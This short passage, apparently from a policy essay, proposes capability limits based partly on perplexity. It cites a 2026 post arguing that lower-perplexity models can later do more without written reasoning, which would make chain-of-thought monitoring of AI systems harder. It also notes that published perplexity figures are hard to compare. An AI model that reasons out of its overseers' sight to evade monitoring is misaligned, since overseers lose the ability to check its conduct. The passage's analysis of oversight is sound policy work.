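The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's average error. An error of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among roughly seven equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pre-training can later do more without written reasoning, so perplexity may give some warning that monitoring will become harder. But it doesn't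 capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and values from different laboratories are hard to compare. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.
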